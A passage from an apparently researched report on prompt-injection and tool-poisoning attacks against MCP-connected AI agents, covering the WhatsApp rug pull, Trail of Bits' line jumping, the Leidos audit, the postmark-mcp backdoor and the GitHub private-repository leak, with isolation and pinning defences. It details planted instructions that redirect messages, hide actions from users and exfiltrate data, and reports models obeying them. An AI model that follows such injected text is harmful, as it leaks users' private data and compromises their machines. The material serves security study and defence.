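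In a March 2026 blog post, the protocol's maintainers gave a more convincing account of what MCP adds to the risk (Model Context Protocol, 2026). They accept that models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from an attacker's, with or without MCP. They argue that MCP adds "the ease of assembling the chain", because users routinely combine tools from several servers in one session. The risk therefore depends on the whole session, and nobody can judge whether a tool is safe without knowing what else is connected.

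On this account, Willison is right about the cause, but the protocol is still partly responsible. Developers once had to build such a combination of tools deliberately, whereas now a user can create one by adding a line to a configuration file. A stranger's tool for adding numbers is harmless if the only other tool connected is a calculator, but it becomes dangerous when the user has also connected a mailbox, and the stranger doesn't need to know in advance which users have.

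### What isolation costs

If shared context makes shadowing possible, the obvious defence is to stop sharing it. Maloyan and Namiot measured what this would do to the agent's usefulness by comparing three levels of isolation:

| Isolation between servers | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| User must approve each exchange | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Strict | 8.7% | 61.8% |

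Maloyan and Namiot found that strict isolation prevented most attacks but also about a third of the tasks the agent could otherwise complete, because many useful tasks need information to pass between servers. They give the example of an agent that reads a settings file through one server and then queries a database through another. Asking the user for approval preserved most of the usefulness but left almost a third of the attacks successful. Even this result assumes that users read every request carefully, and they acknowledge that people who see too many requests may start approving them out of habit.

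Instructing the model never to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation lowered the attack success rate only from 61.3 to 47.2 per cent. This is unsurprising, since the model also receives the attacker's conflicting instruction.

The paper proposes AttestMCP, an extension to the protocol in which servers prove their identity and users authorise exchanges between them. According to the paper, AttestMCP reduces the success rate of attacks between servers to 8.7 per cent, but that is the rate under strict isolation. By default, AttestMCP asks the user, and the table gives a rate of 31.7 per cent for that setting. The 87.4 per cent task completion rate applies when users approve exchanges, so it should not be combined with the 8.7 per cent figure.

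Wu and colleagues designed IsolateGPT to isolate apps while still letting them work together. Each app has its own copy of the model and its own context, and a central program chooses the apps and passes requests between them. Quick Ride's instruction about fares had no effect in this system because the model that handled Metro Hail never received it. On a standard set of tasks that required several apps to work together, IsolateGPT and an ordinary system both gave correct final results 95 per cent of the time. IsolateGPT was slower, but the extra time was under 30 per cent for three-quarters of the requests.

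Wu and colleagues also ran 1,598 attacks. In the ordinary system, 20.2 per cent succeeded. In IsolateGPT, 7.6 per cent reached a request for the user's permission, and each request carried a warning. The good results on both tasks and attacks therefore depend on the user granting the legitimate requests and refusing the others.

IsolateGPT's central program still chose which apps to use by reading all their descriptions, without checking whether they were accurate. *ACE* (2025), a paper on a competing design, presents three new attacks on IsolateGPT that exploit these unchecked descriptions and similarly unchecked app outputs. In a system like IsolateGPT, the adding tool's description would still reach the model that plans the task, though not the model that fills in an email's recipient.

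## The WhatsApp demonstration and tools that change after approval

In both experiments of 1 April, the malicious description was there from the start, so a user who read the full text before approving the server could have noticed it. Six days later, Beurer-Kellner and Fischer's *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, 2025) demonstrated a server that would have passed such an inspection. The server made an assistant send WhatsApp messages from their test setup to a stranger's number.

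### A harmless tool on the first launch

The assistant had access to two servers. One was whatsapp-mcp, which the user trusted and which lets an assistant read and send WhatsApp messages. The other belonged to the attacker and offered a single tool that returned a random fact of the day. When this server first ran, the tool had a short, accurate description, which a user would have seen when approving it.

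On the second launch, the server replaced the tool's description with one about WhatsApp. The new description instructed the model to change the recipient of any outgoing message to the attacker's number and to attach the messages the assistant had retrieved earlier. The pretext was that the number was a relay that needed the old messages to verify the user's identity. This was tool shadowing again, but the server withheld the malicious text until the user had approved the tool.

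When the user next asked the assistant to send a message, the model called the trusted server's sending tool with the attacker's number and the stolen text. It never called the fact-of-the-day tool. The approval dialog did not make the leak obvious.

The assistant sent the data to the attacker from the user's own WhatsApp account. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them, but this didn't protect the data, because the assistant could already read the user's messages and the attacker was the recipient.

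Invariant Labs reported that it could easily extract the user's entire chat history "when in context". The planted description contained an instruction to supply the result of any earlier request to list chats, so the attack took only what the assistant had already retrieved, which might be far less than everything on the user's phone. Beurer-Kellner and Fischer showed the attack working in Cursor but did not give a success rate.

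### The gap between approval and use

Invariant Labs calls this kind of change a "rug pull", a cryptocurrency term for when promoters attract investors and then disappear with the money. In an MCP rug pull, a server changes a tool's description after the user has approved the tool, so the model acts on text the user hasn't checked. Programmers call this type of flaw "time of check to time of use".

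In April 2025, some clients showed users a tool's description at installation but, according to Invariant Labs, did not notify them when it changed. The protocol did not require notification, and it allows servers to change their tools, which lets developers add features and correct errors. *ChainWatch* (2026), a paper on detecting multi-step attacks, notes that clients have no built-in way to detect a change made after approval. The specification also does not require a log of tool calls, so an attacker could restore the harmless description after an attack and leave little for an investigator to find. Invariant Labs added that a server could activate the malicious version only briefly, or only for certain users.

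*MCPThreatHive* (2026), a paper on tracking threats to MCP, compares the rug pull to a software supply chain attack, in which an attacker gets malicious code into a product that people already trust. Programmers have long faced this risk with packages, the ready-made code they download from libraries such as npm. A package may be harmless when a programmer first reviews it and malicious after an update. Programmers commonly guard against this by fixing the version, so the computer keeps using the reviewed copy until someone decides to replace it.

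Many people run MCP servers without this precaution. Song, Shen and colleagues point out in *Beyond the Protocol* (2025) that users often start local servers with the commands npx and uvx, which download a package, run it and clean up afterwards. The next time the user starts the server, the command may download a different version.

Pinning the version would not have stopped the WhatsApp attack, however. The fact-of-the-day server contained both descriptions and switched from one to the other on its second launch, so it needed no update. With a remote server, the user has no package to pin, and the server's owner can change the descriptions at any time.

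### A message instead of a malicious server

On 9 April, Beurer-Kellner and Fischer added a second experiment that did not need a malicious server. The attacker only had to know the victim's WhatsApp number and send a message containing instructions for the model. When the assistant used whatsapp-mcp to list recent chats, the message appeared in the tool's output and entered the model's context. The instructions were to redirect the next outgoing message to the attacker and attach the phone numbers of the victim's recent contacts.

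This worked in Cursor, but it leaked contacts rather than the chat history. It was also harder to achieve, because the text from the first experiment did not work as a message until the researchers adapted it to the format of the surrounding tool output. They compared this to early SQL injection attacks, in which attackers also had to fit their text to the command around it.

Even apart from this, they found the second attack slightly more difficult. They suggested that models may treat tool outputs as having less authority than tool descriptions, perhaps because developers train models to follow an "instruction hierarchy" that gives some sources priority over others. Tool outputs are also less prominent in the context, which may make a model less likely to follow them exactly.

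Beurer-Kellner and Fischer did not test this hypothesis, and later results do not clearly support it. Song and colleagues tried three kinds of attack on five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Where the attacker put the instructions | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| In outside material that a tool fetched | 81.3% |
| In the description of the tool the user needed | 64.0% |
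| In a description aimed at another server's tool | 52.0% |

If models generally gave descriptions more authority, the first figure should have been the lowest. GPT-4o never carried out the attacks aimed at another server's tool, but it followed instructions in outside material 83 per cent of the time. Li and Gao's false error message, also a tool output, had similarly worked more often than a poisoned description. But both studies put different requests in descriptions and tool outputs, so their results do not isolate the effect of where the text appeared. That would require putting the same request in both places.

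The second attack, whatever its success rate, is much easier to attempt on a large scale because an attacker could send the same message to thousands of phone numbers and wait for someone's assistant to read it.

### Pinning a description

The usual defence against rug pulls is pinning. When the user approves a tool, the client computes a hash of its description and stores it. A hash is a short string of characters derived from the text, and changing even one letter produces a different string. Each time the server sends the description again, the client recomputes the hash and compares it with the stored one. If they differ, the client warns the user or blocks the tool.

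Pinning would have stopped the first WhatsApp experiment, because the description on the second launch would not have matched the approved one. It would not have stopped the second experiment, in which the attack arrived as a message and no tool description changed. It also would not have stopped the poisoned adding tool of 1 April, because that tool's description was already malicious when the user approved it, and a matching fingerprint shows only that a description has not changed since approval.

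The fingerprint also has to cover the tool's schema, which includes a short description of each input. According to *MCPThreatHive*, attackers can hide instructions in the schema. A client that fingerprinted only the main description would miss a change there.

Honest changes are harder to handle. Developers often reword descriptions and add inputs, and a fingerprint cannot distinguish these edits from an attack. Someone has to read the new text, and people tire of doing so. Song and colleagues interviewed 20 people, mostly developers, researchers and students, and nine said that after their first few uses they no longer examined warnings and permission requests closely. Only one participant, who had more than five years' experience, had identified all the malicious servers in an earlier exercise. That person said they might read the early requests but would soon tire of this and "just approve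 everything by default".

### What server directories check

Server directories could in principle inspect their listings for all users. Song and colleagues tested whether Smithery, MCP.so and Glama did so. These were three of the largest directories, with more than 25,000 listings between them in June 2025. The researchers submitted a server with a weather tool whose code called a hidden second function. An attacker could have put anything in this function, but the researchers kept it harmless and stated in the project's documentation that the server simulated malicious behaviour.

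All three directories listed the server without a warning, and Glama labelled it safe to use. Song and colleagues removed it after the test and reported that it had affected no users. They concluded that the directories' audits were inadequate.

The test only partly supports this conclusion. The concealed function did nothing harmful, so a scanner looking for harmful code would have been right to pass it. The documentation is better evidence, because it openly described the server as a simulated attack and the directories still accepted it. The test does not show how the directories would have treated a server that stole files.

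The directories linked to the servers' code on GitHub rather than hosting it, so its owner could change it after the check. A safety label therefore applied only to the code as it was on the day of the inspection, a limitation that better scanning would not remove.

Song and colleagues then built a mock directory of 13 servers, four of them malicious, and asked the 20 participants to choose servers for a travel-planning assistant. Fifteen chose at least one malicious server. Participants picked 3.15 servers on average, and three picked at random would include a malicious one about 71 per cent of the time. The participants therefore did no better than chance, although nobody had yet told them to look for danger.

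Even after the researchers revealed that four servers were malicious, eight participants could not identify any of them. Only one person correctly explained how the rug pull server worked. Spotting such a server is difficult even for an expert, because it may look harmless if inspected before it changes. At least 14 participants said that star ratings, verified icons and similar assurances made them more trusting.

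Directories run by the AI companies now do more to vet servers. Anthropic's *Connector verification* describes two levels of review for the servers in its directory, which it calls connectors. Anthropic has reviewed "Verified" connectors for quality and security, while "Community" ones have passed only automated checks. Users see a reminder of this before they connect a Community server. But the same page warns that developers can change a connector's tools at any time, whatever its label.

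OpenAI's public directory addresses later changes more directly. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, the company reviews each plugin before listing it and then scans its MCP server daily. If the developer has changed a tool, the new definition goes live once it passes automated checks. If the scan flags a problem, users keep the previously approved definition. This spares users from reading every edit, but a malicious description that the checks miss could still reach them.

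### The Postmark package

The April demonstrations involved no real victims. In September 2025, the security company Koi found an MCP server that was copying its users' emails to an outside address. Koi called it the first malicious MCP server seen in real use.

The server was an npm package called postmark-mcp, which let AI assistants send email through the delivery service Postmark. Postmark had an MCP server of the same name on GitHub but had never published it on npm. Someone copied the official code and uploaded it to npm. Postmark later said that the package had impersonated it and that its own service was unaffected.

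The early versions worked normally, but in version 1.0.16 the developer added a line of code that blind-copied every email to an address at another domain. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, records that the package "turned malicious" in that version.

According to the security news site The Hacker News (2025), the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released version 1.0.16 on 17 September, so the 15 clean versions before it spanned about two days. This makes it hard to believe Koi's description of the package as one that had earned developers' trust over those versions and become part of their daily work. Users probably trusted it mainly because it had Postmark's name and working code.

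Koi's estimate of the damage is also weak. It reported 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that 20 per cent were in active use, and estimated that about 300 organisations were losing 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. Koi called these figures guesses. The Hacker News gives a total of 1,643 downloads, which would include any copies downloaded before the malicious version appeared. Downloading the package also does not mean that anyone sent email through it. The package did contain a backdoor, but the number of emails it stole is unknown.

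Koi contacted the developer, who did not reply and deleted the package from npm. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) warned that copies already installed would keep running until users removed them.

In both the Postmark case and the WhatsApp rug pull, a server became malicious after people had started using it. The fact-of-the-day server in the WhatsApp attack changed a tool description to manipulate the model, whereas the Postmark package changed its own code. The model called the email tool with the right recipient and the server then added another, so a user who carefully checked every tool call would have seen nothing wrong.

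The two cases also need different defences. Pinning the tool's description would not have caught the Postmark change, because Snyk found that the blind copy was the only notable difference between version 1.0.15 and the malicious 1.0.18. Pinning the package version would have protected anyone who had installed a clean version, but it would have failed against the fact-of-the-day server. Snyk acknowledged that the attack was an ordinary code backdoor and did not involve prompts, but it still recommended a scanner that looks for poisoned descriptions.

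### Do clients now warn of changes?

Cursor corrected a related weakness in the summer of 2025. In *CVE-2025-54136*, Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) examined the configuration file that specifies which program Cursor runs as a server. Cursor required the user's approval when a server's entry first appeared in the file, but it tied that approval only to the entry's name. Someone with write access to a shared project could replace the harmless command in an approved entry with a malicious one, and Cursor would run it without requiring new approval.

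The researchers, from the security company Check Point, reported this on 16 July, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. When the researchers tested the new version, any change to the entry, even an added space, triggered a new request for approval. The fix did not cover tool descriptions, so the fact-of-the-day server could still change its description without changing its configuration.

Among the large products, ChatGPT's workspaces for businesses and schools have the strictest controls on changes to tool descriptions. OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* explains that when an administrator approves a server, ChatGPT stores a snapshot of its tools and their inputs. Later changes take effect only after an administrator reviews the differences between the old and new versions and publishes them. New tools are off by default. Under this system, the second description of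 the fact-of-the-day tool should not have reached the model without an administrator's approval.

However, ChatGPT does not notify administrators when a tool has changed and needs review. They have to refresh the tool list themselves to see what has changed. Calls to a tool that no longer matches its snapshot may fail, but the error message does not indicate that an update is waiting.

Anthropic leaves more of this to the user. In an early help page, it warned that developers might change a tool's behaviour without telling users, and said it tried to block suspicious calls. Its current guidance still advises users who add servers themselves to "monitor for unexpected changes in tool behavior". Zapier, which runs a widely used MCP server, says in its troubleshooting advice that Claude Desktop updates its tool list when it restarts, or automatically within a few hours.

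*MCP-38* stated in March 2026 that MCP clients did not alert users when a tool's definition changed. This is too broad if it includes configuration files, since Cursor asks for approval again when those change, but it fits what OpenAI and Anthropic say about tool descriptions. ChatGPT's workspaces protect users by delaying changes rather than announcing them. A snapshot covers only the definition that the server sends to the client, so if a remote server kept its definitions unchanged but began copying emails, as the Postmark package did, the snapshot would still match.

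## The April 2025 reports from Leidos and Trail of Bits

Two other security teams published attacks on MCP in the same month as Invariant Labs. *MCP Safety Audit* (Radosevich and Halloran, 2025), from the American defence and technology contractor Leidos, showed that models could use ordinary, unmodified MCP servers to compromise a user's computer. Radosevich and Halloran do not cite Invariant Labs and last checked their web sources on 28 March, so they probably worked independently. On 21 April, the security company Trail of Bits described "line jumping", its name for an attack through tool descriptions.

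### Dangerous requests to ordinary servers

Radosevich and Halloran tested Claude 3.7 in Claude Desktop, and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta. They used four servers from the official MCP repository:

- Filesystem reads and edits files.
- Slack posts messages in the workplace chat service of that name.
- Chroma searches a database of stored documents.
- Everything is a test server. One of its tools prints the computer's environment variables, where developers often keep the keys to online services.

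The researchers tried to get the models to do three kinds of harm: malicious code execution, remote access, and credential theft. In the first, the model adds a command to a startup file so that a backdoor opens whenever the user opens a terminal. In the second, the model adds the attacker's SSH key to those the computer accepts.

In the simplest tests, the researchers typed the requests themselves, and Claude's responses were inconsistent. Claude decoded a backdoor command disguised as a string of numbers, explained the danger and refused to add it. When a similar command was in plain text, Claude warned that it could expose the computer but added it anyway. Claude refused to add another backdoor even after the researchers claimed they would lose a million dollars without it. It refused one request to install an SSH key but carried out another without mentioning security.

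Llama carried out all three kinds of attack, refusing only when the request included openly harmful words such as "hack" or "steal". Radosevich and Halloran concluded that testing a model's refusals can give "a false sense of security", and that developers should also restrict what their servers can do.

These direct requests pose little threat by themselves, because the attacker has to be at the user's keyboard. Radosevich and Halloran acknowledge this but see a greater risk in shared offices. However, someone at an unlocked computer could usually edit the file without Claude's help. The computer's owner may also have a good reason to install an SSH key, so Claude would not always be right to refuse.

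The paper reports individual conversations but no refusal rates. Halloran later measured refusal rates in *Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), giving five smaller open models 115 harmful requests with no obvious warning words and sending each request ten times. The best model refused 35 per cent of the time. Further safety training never raised a model's rate above 47 per cent, but adding relevant examples of good and bad responses to the prompt raised the best model's rate from 35 to 95 per cent. Halloran tested the method's effect on helpfulness using general conversation and a different set of examples, so the results do not show how often a model given the security examples would refuse legitimate work on files.

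### Instructions in a retrieved document

Radosevich and Halloran also demonstrated an attack that did not require access to the user's keyboard. The attacker publishes a document containing instructions for a model. The user downloads it and asks Claude to add it to a Chroma database. When the user later asks Claude to search the database for information about MCP, the search returns the attacker's text.

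In one test, Claude then used the Everything server to find keys for OpenAI and Hugging Face and sent them over Slack. In another, it used the Filesystem server to install the attacker's SSH key. The researchers call this "retrieval-agent deception". It is indirect prompt injection through a tool's output. All the servers involved were working as intended.

However, the user in these tests had also told Claude to carry out any actions that the search returned. Claude could reasonably have taken this as permission to obey the document, so the tests are weaker evidence than if the user had only asked for information. In the Slack test, the attacker would also have needed access to the victim's Slack workspace to read the keys.

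In May 2025, *MCP Safety Training* (Halloran, 2025) showed that an attack could work without the user downloading a file. Halloran placed instructions at the bottom of a web page with a vegan chili recipe and asked Claude to save the page to a database. A later search led Claude to give the attacker access to the computer. In one of the two tests, Claude recognised that the instructions were malicious but followed them anyway.

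### The Leidos scanner

Radosevich and Halloran released McpSafetyScanner, a program that uses several AI agents to look for ways to misuse a server. The user supplies the configuration file that lists their servers. A "hacker" agent retrieves the servers' tools and works out possible attacks. An "auditor" agent then searches the web, research papers and Hacker News for similar weaknesses and ways to prevent them, and a "supervisor" agent writes the report. The agents ran on GPT-4o and took less than a minute per report.

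The researchers call the scanner accurate because it identified the methods they had used in their own attacks. For example, it warned that an attacker could use the Filesystem server to install an SSH key, and recommended stricter file permissions. But they tested it on the same four servers, and any server that can edit files could be misused this way. The test does not show whether the scanner can distinguish a safe server from a faulty one.

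Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VIPER-MCP*, tested this scanner on 260 servers, half of which had known programming flaws. The scanner missed 83 of the 130 vulnerable servers and flagged 56 of the 130 safe ones. They found that it often treated a tool's normal ability to read files as evidence of a problem. It also missed flaws deep in a server's code because it only examined the server from outside. They compared it with their own product, which missed 10 vulnerable servers and raised no false alarms. The test did not include poisoned descriptions, so it does not show how well the scanner would detect them.

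### Line jumping

Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* describes an attack that begins as soon as a client connects to a malicious server and loads its tool descriptions. The name is an analogy to getting past a checkpoint before the guards are in place. The article acknowledges that other researchers called the attack "tool poisoning".

Trail of Bits demonstrated it with a tool that supposedly described the user's computer. In the tool's description, Trail of Bits wrote that the computer ran an unusual operating system on which every command needed a certain prefix. The prefix was itself a command to let every account on the machine read and change the user's files. The description also contained an instruction to the model not to mention this to the user, and it presented the tool as a legal compliance requirement.

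Trail of Bits reported that all the clients and models it tested followed the instruction when using other tools, but it named only Claude Desktop and gave no success rates. As in Invariant Labs' email redirection attack, the model did not need to call the malicious tool.

*MCP-ITP*, a 2026 paper, studied this kind of attack using software to generate the malicious descriptions. Shaikh and Montaruli cite a success rate of 84.2 per cent from it. An attacker who wrote a description by hand might succeed less often, so this figure is not an estimate for the Trail of Bits example.

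### Two broken promises

Trail of Bits argued that line jumping breaks two guarantees of MCP's design. One is that a tool can cause harm only when the model calls it, which Trail of Bits derived from the specification's rule that clients must get the user's consent before calling any tool. A poisoned description defeats the purpose of this rule because it can influence the model even if the model never calls the malicious tool.

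The Model Context Protocol specification does not guarantee that an uncalled tool is harmless. In the demonstration, the model had to run the altered command through a trusted tool, so the user could still have been asked to approve it.

Trail of Bits considered this poor protection. Many programming tools let users turn off approval for commands, and people often ask an assistant for help with tasks they do not understand well. The article uses the term "human-as-the-rubber-stamp" for a user such as a beginner who asks how to check their disk space and may not recognise a dangerous prefix on the command.

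Trail of Bits gave another example that supports the argument better, in which a poisoned tool description could instruct the model to introduce security flaws into the code it writes for the user. The model could do this in an ordinary reply, with no tool call for anyone to approve. Trail of Bits did not report testing this.

The other promise is that servers are isolated from one another. Unlike the first, it is in the specification, and it still appears on the current Model Context Protocol architecture page.

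Trail of Bits pointed out that a malicious server can send instructions to other servers without connecting to them directly, because the model can relay messages between them. A trusted server then receives the instruction as an ordinary request from the client, as in Invariant Labs' example of the redirected email.

### Leaked conversations

A malicious server can also use the model to collect information. On 23 April, Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* presented a tool whose description contained an instruction for the model to send the tool the whole conversation whenever a chosen phrase appeared. An attacker could choose a common expression, or target valuable conversations by choosing a pattern such as a bank account number.

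The article argued that this would be harder to notice than taking over a computer because the tool would stay inactive until the phrase appeared. People often share passwords, business plans and other sensitive information with assistants, and a server that remained connected could collect conversations for weeks or months. The article did not name the model or client, or report how often the attack worked.

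This attack requires a call to the malicious tool, because the conversation leaves the client only when the model includes it in the tool's input. The tool's description contains the instruction to do so, which the model reads before any call. A client that displayed the full input would give the user a chance to stop the leak. The attack is therefore a better example of broken isolation than of a tool causing harm without being called.

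Trail of Bits' later summary, *Model Context Protocol*, lists two more MCP attacks that the company published in the series. One used terminal control codes to hide text from the user while leaving it readable to the model. The other concerned servers that stored passwords and keys in files that other accounts on the computer could read. This is an ordinary programming mistake that an attacker could exploit without a language model.

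### The July 2025 wrapper

In July, Trail of Bits released a test version of mcp-context-protector, a program that sits between a client and a server and checks their messages. The company's *We built the security layer MCP always needed* explains that the program behaves like an MCP server, so people can use it without modifying their existing software.

When the user adds a server, the wrapper blocks all its tools and withholds their descriptions from the client until the user reviews and approves them in a separate command-line program. The wrapper pins the approved text and blocks any tool that later changes. It also blocks the whole server if the general instructions the server gives the model change.

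Users can turn on two further protections. One passes tool outputs to a detection program, such as Meta's LlamaFirewall, and quarantines anything suspicious until the user reviews it. The other makes hidden terminal codes visible.

Trail of Bits preferred this design to scanning a server only once, because a single scan would miss malicious text added in a later update. It also compared the wrapper with ETDI, a proposed extension to MCP that uses digital signatures to verify tool definitions. ETDI could be a more lasting solution, but both client and server developers would have to adopt it.

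The wrapper has no access to the user's conversation with the model, so it can't check whether a tool call, such as one that emails a stranger, matches what the user asked for. LlamaFirewall has a feature that checks the whole conversation for such mismatches, but the wrapper can't use it. Trail of Bits could have obtained the conversation with the same trick it had used in its attack, but rejected the idea of breaking one security control to build another.

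Like any form of pinning, the wrapper depends on careful human review. Because users would tire of reviewing frequent updates, Trail of Bits recommended that organisations have security engineers review changes centrally. Trail of Bits gave no figures for how many attacks the wrapper catches.

The wrapper would help against only some of the Leidos attacks. Reviewing and pinning the servers' descriptions would have made no difference, because the descriptions were genuine. Scanning tool outputs might have caught the instructions in the retrieved document, but not a dangerous request that the user typed.

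### One flaw or several?

The teams' demonstrations differ mainly in where the harmful instructions came from:

| Demonstration | Source of the instructions | Malicious server? |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant Labs: adding tool | Tool description | Yes |
| Trail of Bits: command prefix | Tool description | Yes |
| Trail of Bits: leaked conversation | Tool description | Yes |
| Radosevich and Halloran: retrieved document | Tool output | No |
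| Radosevich and Halloran: direct requests | User's message | No |

Line jumping and tool poisoning are the same flaw. Invariant Labs published the method almost three weeks before Trail of Bits did, though Trail of Bits later described line jumping on its blog as a vulnerability "we discovered". *MCP-ITP* (2026) credits Beurer-Kellner and Fischer with first revealing how serious the flaw was. Trail of Bits contributed a clearer account of why approving tool calls is not enough, and new examples of what an attacker could do.

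The retrieved document exploits the same underlying weakness, because the model again treats an outsider's text as an instruction. In their list of 25 MCP attacks, Shaikh and Montaruli put poisoned descriptions and malicious tool outputs in separate classes because the text enters at different points. But they assign both to the injection category in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses.

*MCP-ITP* argues that tool poisoning is a separate and more difficult kind of attack, because injection texts written for tool outputs rarely work in tool descriptions, as Wang and colleagues found. But the two attacks could require different wording and still exploit the same weakness.

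The direct requests expose a separate problem, because the model does what the user asks and no outsider's text enters the context. Even if a model could perfectly distinguish the user's instructions from everyone else's, that would not settle whether it should install a backdoor when the user asks for one.

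## The GitHub private-repository leak of May 2025

On 26 May 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner showed in Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* that an attack could succeed when the user made only an ordinary request. A message from an outsider led Claude to publish private information from a GitHub account used for the demonstration. The document that Radosevich and Halloran planted in their earlier attack had worked partly because the user told Claude to carry out any actions it found there.

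### From a public issue to a public pull request

GitHub stores code in repositories, which can be public or private. Anyone with an account can normally file an issue, such as a bug report or feature request, in a public repository. GitHub's official MCP server lets an assistant read issues, read and edit files, and open pull requests, which are proposed changes that the owner can accept or reject. Anyone can read a pull request in a public repository, even if the owner never accepts it.

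The demonstration account had a public repository with a simple version of the game Pac-Man, and several private repositories with personal projects and information about the owner. The attack had five steps:

1. The attacker filed an issue in the Pac-Man repository, suggesting that its author deserved more recognition. The issue contained a request to collect information about the author from all the author's repositories, add it to the project's introductory README file, and list the author's other projects. The attacker also claimed that the author did not care about privacy.
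2. The owner asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Claude Desktop, to look at the repository's open issues.
3. Claude fetched the issues through the GitHub server, and the attacker's text entered its context.
4. Claude read the private repositories, which the owner's credentials allowed it to do.
5. Claude opened a pull request in the Pac-Man repository containing what it had found.

The pull request revealed the names of private projects, including Jupiter Star, as well as the owner's salary and plan to move to South America. The attacker never had access to the private repositories and did not break into GitHub. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* noted that the proof of concept used no bug in the server, which is an open-source program separate from the GitHub platform.

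Anthropic had launched Claude 4 only four days earlier. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner argued that their successful attack on it showed that alignment was not enough to prevent such attacks. They published a record of the conversation but no success rate, so it is unclear how often Claude would have followed the planted request.

### Toxic agent flows

Invariant Labs calls this a "toxic agent flow", in which injected text sets off a harmful sequence of calls to trusted tools. The owner might reasonably want an assistant to list issues, read private files or open a pull request. The combination was harmful because a stranger's text determined which files Claude read and where it put the contents.

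The server was GitHub's own, its tool descriptions were genuine, and it carried out each call correctly, so this was not tool poisoning. Vetting the server or pinning its descriptions would not have stopped the attack. The WhatsApp message of 9 April had already shown that an attacker did not need a malicious server. The new demonstration extended this to private repositories, where companies keep their code, and to an official server with about 14,000 stars on GitHub.

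Milanta and Beurer-Kellner wrote that "GitHub alone cannot resolve this vulnerability through server-side patches". A commenter called kiitos disagreed in the Hacker News discussion *GitHub MCP exploited*, arguing that the server should never let an agent mix public and private repositories. Another commenter, michaelmior, asked how the server could know that two separate calls were connected.

A server could keep a record of each session and refuse to write to a public repository after reading a private one. But that record would not include text that the agent received from the user's other servers, or data that left through them. GitHub could therefore have blocked this example, but not every attack of the same kind.

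Filtering out instructions is also difficult because people write issues to get something done. The commenter nstart pointed out that Microsoft, which owns GitHub, was promoting coding agents that act on issues. An agent that ignored every request in an issue could not do this work. The attacker's request also looked normal, since people often ask for improvements to a README.

### The lethal trifecta

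Willison wrote about the disclosure on the day it appeared and described it as an example of the "lethal trifecta". Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, developed the idea three weeks later. An attacker can steal data through an agent that has all three of these:

- **Access to private data.** In the demonstration, this was the contents of the private repositories.
- **Exposure to untrusted content.** The agent read issues that anyone could write.
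- **A way to send data out.** The agent could open a pull request that anyone could read.

Removing any one of these three capabilities would have prevented the leak. Without access to the private repositories, the agent would have had no private data to publish. If it had not read issues written by outsiders, it would not have received the attacker's request. If it had been unable to write publicly, the private data would have stayed in the owner's conversation.

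In April, Willison had worried mainly about users who combined several servers. GitHub's server provided all three parts by itself, so connecting just one trusted product could put a user at risk.

Willison noted that companies had promptly fixed most earlier leaks in their own AI products, usually by closing the route through which data escaped. Closing that route is harder with MCP because users choose the combination of tools. If GitHub stopped its server from writing to public repositories, an agent might still send the data by email or include it in a web address. Willison warned that even loading an image can send information to an attacker.

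The trifecta describes the conditions for stealing data but doesn't estimate how likely a theft is. It also leaves out other kinds of damage. An attacker who cannot steal data might still get an agent to delete files or add a security flaw to the owner's code.

### Had the user granted too much access?

Many commenters on Hacker News thought the user was to blame. An MCP server connects to GitHub with an access token, a credential that determines what the server may do on the user's behalf. The commenter losvedir pointed out that GitHub offers fine-grained tokens, which a user can restrict to one repository. With a token for the Pac-Man repository alone, Claude could not have read the private repositories, and the attack would have failed. Another commenter, mirzap, asked why anyone would call it an exploit when the user had given the agent permission to read the data.

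Others replied that the user had given permission to the agent, not to the person who filed the issue. This was another confused deputy attack, because the attacker used the agent's access to get some of the contents of private repositories they could not read themselves. That makes it a clearer breach than tool poisoning by a local server, whose author could often have stolen the same files directly.

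The commenter vel0city compared the agent to a build server, a machine that automatically tests new code. If a build server's token covers private repositories, someone who submits a malicious build file might be able to steal from them too. The comparison is fair with regard to the token, but programmers know that a build server runs the files it receives, whereas most people would not expect an issue, which is ordinary text, to set off anything.

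Beurer-Kellner agreed in the discussion that overly broad tokens were part of the problem. He said people want general agents that they do not have to unlock one repository at a time, so they grant broad access and trust the model. He preferred to restrict what an agent can do with a token as it works, and his company sold a product for this purpose.

Narrow tokens can also be hard to set up. The commenter ljm recalled 20 to 30 separate permissions and could imagine people giving up and creating a token with access to everything. Another commenter, JoshMandel, had opened a second GitHub account to keep Google's coding agent Jules away from most of his repositories. Someone then told him that GitHub's settings already let him limit Jules to repositories he chose.

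Defra's *Official Technical Assessment*, a review of the GitHub server for use in the UK government, also states that users habitually grant too much access. It concludes that the server's security depends entirely on the credentials it receives.

The objection is correct for this example, because the owner only wanted help with one public repository. It is less helpful when a task needs both public and private code. For example, a company might publish a library and use it in a private product. An agent fixing a bug that affects both would need access to both repositories, and a token that gave it that access would also allow the leak. When one commenter called the problem "trivial to solve with standard security best practices", Willison disagreed and asked which practices would help.

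### Approving each call

By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to approve each tool call. If the dialogs displayed the full inputs, an attentive owner could have stopped the leak when Claude asked to read private repositories for a task about a public one, or when it asked to open a pull request containing the owner's salary.

One commenter argued that the attack therefore required the user to turn this protection off. But careless approval would have had the same result. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner wrote that many users already chose "Always Allow" and stopped monitoring individual actions.

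Human approval again demands the user's attention, since an agent working through a list of issues may make dozens of harmless calls. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* called the problem "confirmation fatigue". Microsoft later added in *Information-flow control* that human approval removes the autonomy that makes agents useful. Some products now rely less on approval. Willison reported that in 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode", which asks for approval less often, the default on several plans of its programming agent Claude Code.

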